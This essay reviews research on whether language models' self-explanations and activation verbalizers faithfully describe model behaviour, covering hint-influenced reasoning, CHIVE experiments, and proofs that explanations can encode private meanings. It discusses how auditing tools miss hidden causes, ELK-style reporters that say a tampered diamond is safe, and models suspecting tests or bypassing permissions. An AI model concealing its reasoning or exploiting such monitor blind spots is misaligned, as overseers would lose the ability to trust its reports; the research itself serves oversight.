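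Training only a copy of the model keeps these labels true. But if the model is trained to explain its own current behavior, the training may change that behavior and make some of the labels false. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a test of how many false labels this training can tolerate. At every step, the researchers regenerated the labels so that a fixed share agreed with the model's current behavior and the rest were random wrong answers. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behavior better than they matched the original model's. When 60% or less agreed, they matched neither. The threshold comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and from questions with hints.

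Explanations in ordinary conversation rarely have an exact label. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, therefore made labels that were only more likely than usual to be faithful. For each word w in a sentence x, they covered the word and measured how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

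I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The word with the largest drop became the explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model had called negative, that word might be "hate". They also used the word to make labels for two other kinds of explanation. One was the sentence with the word covered, and the other was a new sentence meant to reverse the answer, such as "I love waking up early".

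An explanation passed their test if editing the sentence accordingly changed the model's answer. On sentiment questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's own one-word explanations passed 12% of the time before training, and the constructed labels passed only 34% of the time. The labels may still be close to the best possible, because many sentences stay negative whichever single word is removed. After training, the model's explanations passed 30% of the time. Across two model sizes, three tasks and three kinds of explanation, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on one kind of explanation also tended to improve the others. Training on correct answers to the tasks didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from learning about the model's behavior rather than from getting better at the tasks.

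### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

An explanation of a decision should help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. If a model answers B because of a professor's opinion in the prompt, a reader of the explanation should expect a different answer without the professor. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made this the reward. The model reasons about a question that contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and separately answers the question without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if

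g( x, r, y, x′ ) = y′

where g is the simulator's prediction, x, r and y are the original question, reasoning and answer, and x′ and y′ are the question without the cue and the model's real answer to it.

If the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it up to ten times to state the cue's influence, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely. This method was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. Unlike Ferreira and colleagues' remedy, it doesn't penalize the model for relying on the cue, as long as the reasoning makes this clear.

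Mentioning the professor every time would not be a good strategy. Hase and Potts measured success with

√( TPR · (1 − FPR) )

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies and FPR the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. Reasoning that always blamed the cue would push both to 100%, for a score of zero. Training raised the score by 35 points. When the altered question was not about a cue but, for example, asked for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an option instead of for it. The model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, and not to explain its answers in general.

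All of these cues were planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unplanted causes of behavior. Their program, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out an unexpected behavior, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

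The experiments also show how a plausible explanation can be wrong. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in every response, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, and they leave out anything in between. Leaving a gap guards against chance, since the measured rate of a behavior that occurs half the time is typically off by about 9 points in a sample of 30 responses.

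They then gave another model a transcript and a claim and had it estimate the probability that the claim was true. Some of these predictors could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the target, Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
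|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target and with more tool uses per claim. The tools did change predictions. With the NLA, for example, Claude more often concluded that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

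The main problem seems to be that the tools describe what is in an activation but not what causes the model's behavior. Among 479 edits that changed a behavior, the NLA's explanations explicitly named the edited feature as the cause in only three cases. For example, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool, and changing that value eliminated the behavior. But the NLA's explanations described generating examples of famous streamers. This was plausible because xqc is a famous streamer, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default value would have no effect.

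Planted secrets may therefore make these tools look better than they are. A secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it, while a reader can usually find the cause of an ordinary behavior in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools contributed to a well-known success, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. Given only a description of the behavior, Claude Opus 4.5 included that cause in its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all 10.

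Karvonen and colleagues discuss the test's limits in a summary of the work. Most of the behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. In real audits, people more often use the tools to support claims about a model's beliefs, for instance that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But such a claim is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief, which is also a claim about cause and effect.

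### Training on the outcomes

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own transcripts, paired with about 37,000 claims, and trained it to answer yes or no to each claim. They then tested it on a task that wasn't in the training data, predicting whether its answer would change if a hint were removed. Before training, it answered yes almost every time. Afterward, on posts about personal disputes in which the user had given an opinion, it answered yes for 82% of the answers that the opinion had influenced and 9% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, answered yes for 67% and 12%. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model still raised many false alarms, answering yes for 83% of the influenced answers but also for 53% of the others.

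This skill may not involve any special access to the model's own workings. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the reverse test gave the same result. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but they suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may take more training to appear when the range of behaviors is wider.

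Training on written explanations was less successful. For each behavior, the model learned to reproduce CHIVE's report on the causes and the edits that supported them. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model trained, improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at saying whether a hint had influenced its answer, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On new behaviors, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong.

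These results contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which explanations helped another model predict answers to related questions. Those questions were about classification decisions based on tables of facts, whereas CHIVE selects behaviors because they are surprising. The kind of task also mattered in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), where explanations helped users predict how a model would summarize news but were less useful for medical suggestions.

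### Compared with object labels

The object labels in MSCOCO record what annotators saw in a photograph. Editing a dog out of the photograph doesn't reveal why the original looks as it does. But researchers can alter a model and rerun it, so they can directly test what causes its behavior and produce new labels whenever they need them. A full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars.

MSCOCO's labels are meant to be complete for the kinds of object they cover, so a captioning reward can count omissions as well as inventions. An experiment on a model tests one possible cause and doesn't show how many others there are. Renaming the inputs of randomNum nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake, but so did renaming just one of them, and an explanation that mentioned only "max" would be correct but incomplete. As with an NLA's explanation, recall can't be calculated because there is no full list to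 compare against. The experiments are also biased toward behavior that has a simple cause. The researchers kept 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma after balancing true and false claims and removing those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't reappear. The tools were no more helpful on the full set.

Measured outcomes compare well with human labels on noise. If someone doubts that an edit changed a behavior, they can run the model another hundred times, and the result doesn't depend on who suggested the edit. An annotator who leaves out a coffee table because the category list has only dining tables will leave out the next one too. Measured outcomes lose this advantage when someone has to put them into words, which is where the Neuronpedia labels went wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained on CHIVE's written explanations but don't treat them as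 ground truth. The most reliable labels are therefore answers to yes-or-no questions, but an auditor usually wants to know why the model behaved as it did.

Transfer is a problem for both captioning and self-explanation. VinVL Base invented far more objects in its captions for the unfamiliar NoCaps images, and Hase and Potts's model didn't learn to report cues against an answer. CHIVE's yes-or-no training transferred better, carrying over to hints and to conversations from an automated auditing tool. People could measure transfer in captioning by labeling the NoCaps photographs and counting the errors. But Karvonen and colleagues note that there may be no clean edit for testing whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behavior. Without one, there is no label to measure transfer against.

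## Where the comparison fails: no one can look at the source

Two people who disagree about whether a caption should mention a frisbee can look at the photograph, but nobody can settle a disagreement about an activation by looking at it. This makes self-explanations harder to reward than captions. Most of the claims researchers can check are not the ones auditors care about. It is hard to tell a good guess from a genuine reading of the activation, and nothing outside the two trained models determines what their words mean. Training a model to explain itself can also change the states it is supposed to describe. Experiments on the model avoid some of these problems, in ways that have no equivalent for photographs.

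### Claims about the text and claims about the model

The confabulation rates for NLAs concern claims about the text the target model was reading. Auditors usually want to know about something else, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld show how one explanation can mix the two. It might say that a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Anyone can check the first claim against the text, but the second is about the model's processing, and the reconstructor may not need it. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reward would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

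Researchers disagree about whether errors in claims about the text are evidence of errors in the claims that can't be checked. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites an evaluation that found a contradicted claim in nearly every NLA explanation, and concludes that the uncheckable claims deserve little confidence. That is a sensible default, but the inference is weak. An activation may have lost a name from three paragraphs earlier and still contain a strong signal about what the model will do next, in which case false names would reveal little about the rest of the explanation. Favorable results for claims about the text don't carry over to the uncheckable claims either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but all the claims they deleted were about the text.

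Denamganaï measured more directly what a reader learns from an explanation. A language model read a conversation and wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then edited the account into up to eight false versions, each with one or two false claims, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". Another language model, standing in for a human auditor, read the NLA's explanation and picked the account the explanation supported.

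Rivals sometimes give themselves away by their wording, so the study also had the reader choose with the explanation of some other conversation in front of it. The result is a floor, and the reader's gain is

(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the score is the average share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting half. With Qwen2.5-7B's explanations, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the explanations closed 12% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score.

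| What the reader saw | Gain | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of Qwen2.5-7B's activation | 12% | 12.5% |
| Explanation of Gemma-3-12B's activation | 26% | 25% |
| The conversation itself | 99.7% | 92% |

Explanations were much more useful for finding the right conversation. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, most ways of reading Qwen's explanations gained between 58% and 74%. The explanations are like a caption that helps a reader pick out the right beach photograph but not tell whether the red object in it is a lid or a frisbee. An NLA's training never requires explanations to help with that kind of detail, because the reward compares each explanation with one activation and never with a false alternative.

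The contrast in the table is partly a result of how the rivals were selected, because the program kept only those that a judge who could see the conversation was able to reject. The explanations may also not account for all of the loss. A linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict something from an activation, gained only 17% on the same accounts and 5% after rewording, so much of the detail may be missing from the activation or present in a form that a simple formula can't use.

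For claims about the text, the order of the results follows from information theory. If Y is whether an account is true, T the text, h the activation and Z the explanation, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model computes the activation from the text, and the verbalizer writes the explanation from the activation, so neither step can add information about the text. An explanation can tell an auditor something new only about matters that the text doesn't settle. These are also the matters on which the auditor can't check it.

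The study's second experiment concerns one such matter, whether a hint caused the model's answer. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If Qwen switched to D, the hint had caused the answer. In the comparison cases, the hint pointed to the answer Qwen had already given without it. The two kinds of transcript look alike because each shows a hint naming a letter and then Qwen answering with that letter. Readers could tell them apart only by seeing the run without the hint, which none of them saw.

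Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a reader who knew the right answers could do well without learning anything about Qwen. This shortcut didn't work on questions where every hint was wrong. There, the language model that read the explanations gained nothing, and no other way of reading them gained more than 8%. The activations did contain the information, however. A linear probe scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on the two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where guessing scores 0.5. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due.

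So the explanations omitted the cause rather than misstating it. They also didn't reveal which kind of hint the prompt contained. That is a fact about the text, so the problem may not be specific to claims about processing. The study used only one activation per prompt, from just before the answer, and an explanation of an activation at another position might mention the hint. The probe isn't a general solution either, because it was trained on prompts that the extra run had already sorted into influenced and uninfluenced, and nobody can sort prompts by whether the model secretly suspected a test.

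The best counterevidence comes from the audits of Claude. In one case, the model ignored the result from a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The NLA's explanations described the model as relying on a cached answer, which is a claim about processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this claim with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to which. An NLA can therefore be right about processing, at least in a large model. But as Šekrst and Geld observe, independent methods of this kind work best for ordinary behavior. For a hidden suspicion or objective, researchers know the right answer only in models where they planted one.

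### A good guess looks like a reading

If a captioning model guesses that a kitchen has a sink and is right, the caption is useful, and the viewer has no reason to care that it was a guess. An auditor already has the text, so how a verbalizer reaches its answers matters. If it infers what the text was about and reasons from there, its correct answers add nothing, and they make its answers about the model's hidden states look more trustworthy than they are.

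Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this was happening on a standard benchmark. For example, the target model reads about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. The researchers compared two verbalizers, LatentQA and Patchscopes, with the same language model reading the text directly, without activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training.

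| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The figures are averages over six kinds of question. Since a model with only the text did as well or better, a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target beyond its input. The researchers then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. With activations from every word, this method matched or beat LatentQA on four of the six kinds of question. A verbalizer could likewise recover the text and answer from general knowledge.

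To find out whose knowledge the answers came from, the researchers invented people, gave them details such as home countries and favorite foods, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the facts fit the names, so that someone with a Japanese name came from Japan, for example. LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, although its verbalizer had never learned about these people. Accuracy fell to 3% in a second version, where the facts were shuffled among the names, and to zero in a third, where both the names and the facts were fantasy.

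When the facts were shuffled, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. If the target had learned that someone with a Japanese name came from Brazil, the verbalizer was more likely to answer Japan. The researchers also taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that only read activations should have failed almost completely, but LatentQA answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had only a few possible values, but the results fit the suspicion that verbalizers fill in answers from their own training.

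The failures on shuffled and fantasy facts are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, but it may not have retrieved them while processing the questions. In a later test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. If the facts were barely present in the activations, the verbalizer could hardly have found them, and its error was to answer as if it had.

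Captioning models guess too, but Rohrbach and colleagues could compare a wrong word with what the image alone suggested and with what the caption's other words alone suggested. The comparison with other words also works for explanations of activations, and a text-only baseline is now an obvious control. The image comparison has no counterpart, because any model that puts an activation into words has learned from language which things usually go together.

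The best reply is that some verbalizers succeed where guessing from the input should fail. Activation oracles identified secret words that appeared nowhere in the text, and explanations of Qwen's activations helped Qwen more than the text did in estimating when a book was written. These results show that verbalizers can convey more than the input, but not how often they do. An auditor still can't tell whether a single plausible sentence conveys something more or is a guess.

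### Nothing outside the pair fixes what the words mean

The third problem would remain even if every explanation depended on the activation alone. When a verbalizer and a reconstructor are trained together, they only have to agree with each other, so they could end up using ordinary words with unusual meanings. A simple example is a verbalizer that can write only "calm" or "suspicious", and a target model with two kinds of activation.

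| State of the target | Pair A writes | Pair A rebuilds | Pair B writes | Pair B rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ease | "calm" | At ease | "suspicious" | At ease |
| Suspects a test | "suspicious" | Suspects a test | "calm" | Suspects a test |

In pair B, both models swap the two words. Pair B reconstructs every activation exactly as pair A does, so both pairs earn a perfect reward. But an auditor who takes the words in their usual sense is always right with pair A and always wrong with pair B.

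Denamganaï proves that this works for any vocabulary. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any rule that replaces each text with a different one and can be reversed. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, the rebuilt activation is

R( σ⁻¹( σ( V(h) ) ) ) = R( V(h) )

which is the same as before. The reward and the FVE depend only on the original and rebuilt activations, so neither can change. What a reader learns does change, because it depends on whether the pair uses words as the reader does. It follows that no reconstruction score, however high, can certify that a reader will learn something true.

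The same algebra would apply to a captioning model and an image generator trained together from scratch. They could swap the meanings of "cat" and "dog" without being penalized in training, but anyone who saw a photograph next to its caption would notice. Captioning researchers also had scorers like CLIP, which had learned what words mean from pictures that people had described. Nobody has a comparable set of activations described by people who could read them.

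The proof shows only what is possible, and Denamganaï allows that good reconstruction and useful explanations may still go together in practice. An NLA starts from a model already trained on English, and the warm start and KL penalty make a wholesale swap unlikely. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of single words, the explanations usually contained the word expected in ordinary English.

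Private meanings do appear on a smaller scale. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports experiments with small artificial worlds, in which a fixed template generated every text and the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer began using some false words that the reconstructor depended on. Between 53% and 89% of false words mattered to the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered to another that had never seen these explanations. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading.

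Denamganaï ran a similar check on the released NLAs by giving each one's explanations to the other's reconstructor. Qwen's explanations were as useful to Gemma's reconstructor as to Qwen's own. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's did, but only when the true account kept its original wording. So at least one of the two NLAs uses private conventions, but these don't explain why both did so badly at separating true accounts from rivals.

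Human labels may not be enough to solve the problem, even though a label ties a word to something outside the pair. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans tamper with the camera, so that the diamond appears safe when it's gone. To catch this, researchers add a reporter, which uses the AI's internal state to answer questions about what is really happening. They train it on easy cases, where people watching the video are sure of the answer.

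Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. When someone tampers with the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it's safe. On the easy cases they give the same answers, so training doesn't favor the translator. If the people make occasional mistakes, training will favor the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

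The warm start of an NLA teaches the verbalizer to write what a careful reader of the passage would infer, which pushes it toward something like the human simulator. Rewards for agreement with the text have the same effect. For most activations this may do no harm, because the model's state is roughly what a careful reader would expect. But the state differs from what that reader would expect when the model has misread something or is hiding something, and those are the cases auditors look for.

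One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the AI's state, since a simulator needs that state less. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter can get around this by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the many things a person might believe after seeing the video. Its answers then vary with the state without describing it. The false names in NLA explanations look rather similar. The choice of the king who isn't in the passage depends on the activation and fits the dynasty, but a reader might have expected any of several kings.

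Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They don't predict that training would produce the simulator, and they find it plausible that translating would be the most natural way to answer, because the AI already understands the situation. A more practical reply is that labels from experiments record what the model did, not what a person would believe about it. If a model's answer changes when a hint is removed, a simulator will get the label wrong if it predicts that a person would think the hint too silly to matter. Such labels favor the translator, but only for questions an experiment can answer.

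### A source that changes with training

A caption has no effect on the photograph. If it did, a captioning model could mention a frisbee that was not there and earn its reward by adding one to the photograph. Self-explanation training allows something like this whenever it adjusts the model being explained, because the same weights produce both the explanation and what it explains.

Most studies of activations avoid the problem by freezing the target and training a copy. This keeps the labels true and prevents the copy from raising its reward by making the target easier to describe. Freezing is also practical because an auditor wants to examine the model people will use, not one the audit has altered. But these studies don't show what happens when a model learns to explain itself, or when the target keeps changing after its verbalizer has finished training.

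*Introspective Coupling* addresses the first question by training Qwen3-8B itself. The researchers recorded how its answers changed when they removed a hint or other cue, then trained it to report those changes. They minimized

−log p(explanation) + λ · KL( original answers ‖ current answers )

where the first term is ordinary imitation and the second is a penalty for changing how the model answers everything else. The penalty reduced the change in behavior but didn't eliminate it. For example, a model that originally switched from A to B without the hint might now answer B either way. The training label, which says that the answer would change, is then out of date.

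In such cases, the trained model's explanations mostly fitted its current behavior, even though every label described the old behavior. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on personal disputes and 63% on requests that it might refuse. Without the penalty, the model's behavior changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

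The researchers also copied activations between pairs of prompts. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation had come to rely on the same internal states as the answer. It's the best reply to the worry about a changing source, because an explanation that relies on the same states as the behavior can change with it.

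However, the training used imitation, and the change in behavior was an unrewarded side effect. If a model were instead rewarded for agreement between its explanation and its behavior, it could get the reward either by describing its behavior correctly or by changing its behavior to fit an explanation that was easy to produce. Something similar may have happened in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, where unfaithful explanations could become rarer simply because the model relied on the hint less.

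An experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows that a reward can go badly wrong when it reaches the target's internal states. Training moved the target's activations toward the reconstructor's versions of them. At every training strength tried, this removed facts that a probe had been able to read from the activations. Newly trained probes couldn't find them either, so the facts were gone. The model still predicted text as well as before, so its ordinary performance didn't reveal the loss. The equivalent in captioning would be to improve the match between a caption and a photograph by erasing the parts of the photograph that the caption left out.

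Even without such a reward, a frozen target represents the model at only one point in training. In the same study, probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information they had read was still there. A simple formula that translated new activations into the old format restored the probes' accuracy without new labels. These were small models, but a verbalizer may need a similar repair whenever developers update the model it was trained to read.

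The study also deliberately changed the source. During the target's training, it added small predictors that had to recover chosen facts from the activations, which kept those facts easy to read. A new verbalizer for Pythia-160M, a small language model, then named words from the text correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. A probe could also rank the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones almost perfectly. Developers who know in advance what an auditor will ask can make a model easier to describe correctly, which nobody can do for a photograph. However, the method guarantees only that the activations contain a fact, not that the model uses it. Changing the activations that held these facts barely affected what the model did.

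### Checks that no photograph allows

Images can also be hard to read accurately, and from this point of view a model's activations are a harder case of the same problem. MSCOCO's labels and reference captions have gaps, and many caption rewards depended on them. A blurred photograph may not show whether a red object is a lid or a frisbee.

People can fill the gaps in image labels by looking at the image again, but looking at an activation for longer doesn't help. The stronger argument is that researchers can act on a model in ways that make up for not being able to see inside it.

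Šekrst and Geld's standard for a good test is an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of Texas and put in one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the description "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced California's capital. The test uses neither a human label nor a reconstructor, so the result doesn't depend on how plausible the description sounds.

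That experiment took a lot of work for a single prompt. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) made such tests easier for short phrases. In one example, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the expected intermediate step is "black hole". Their method uses single-word clues in the activation, such as "black", to propose candidate phrases. It then runs the model on each phrase in a fixed, unrelated prompt, takes the resulting activations as that phrase's vector, and compares the vector with the original activation.

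On 2,400 prompts for each of five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 37% or 55% of the time, depending on which technique supplied the clues. The prompt helps generate the candidates, so a phrase could be just a good guess here too. But each phrase comes with a vector, which makes the guess testable. When the researchers replaced one concept's vector with another's, the model's answers shifted toward those that fit the replacement.

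Denamganaï proposes a design that would distinguish reading the activations from guessing based on the text. Researchers would keep a conversation the same but push the activations toward one persona or another, producing two internal states for the same text. A reader with only the text could do no better than chance at telling them apart, so a better score would have to come from the activations. The researchers would need to confirm by other means that the push had produced the intended persona, and an artificially altered activation may be unlike any the verbalizer has processed before. Still, a captioning researcher cannot give two photographs the same set of clues and be certain that only the picture differs.

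These checks narrow the gap most for claims that predict what a model will do. They are less useful for deciding what to call the state behind that behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their steering experiment with odd and even numbers as evidence about what Claude believed would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited explanation may have worked like an extra line in the prompt, and that a belief, a record of the instructions and a leaning toward certain answers would all respond the same way. The problem is worse for an unspoken suspicion of being tested. No intervention could confirm a suspicion that made no difference to anything the model did. If the suspicion did affect the model's behavior, researchers could measure the effect, but they would still have to decide whether "suspicion" was the right word for its cause.
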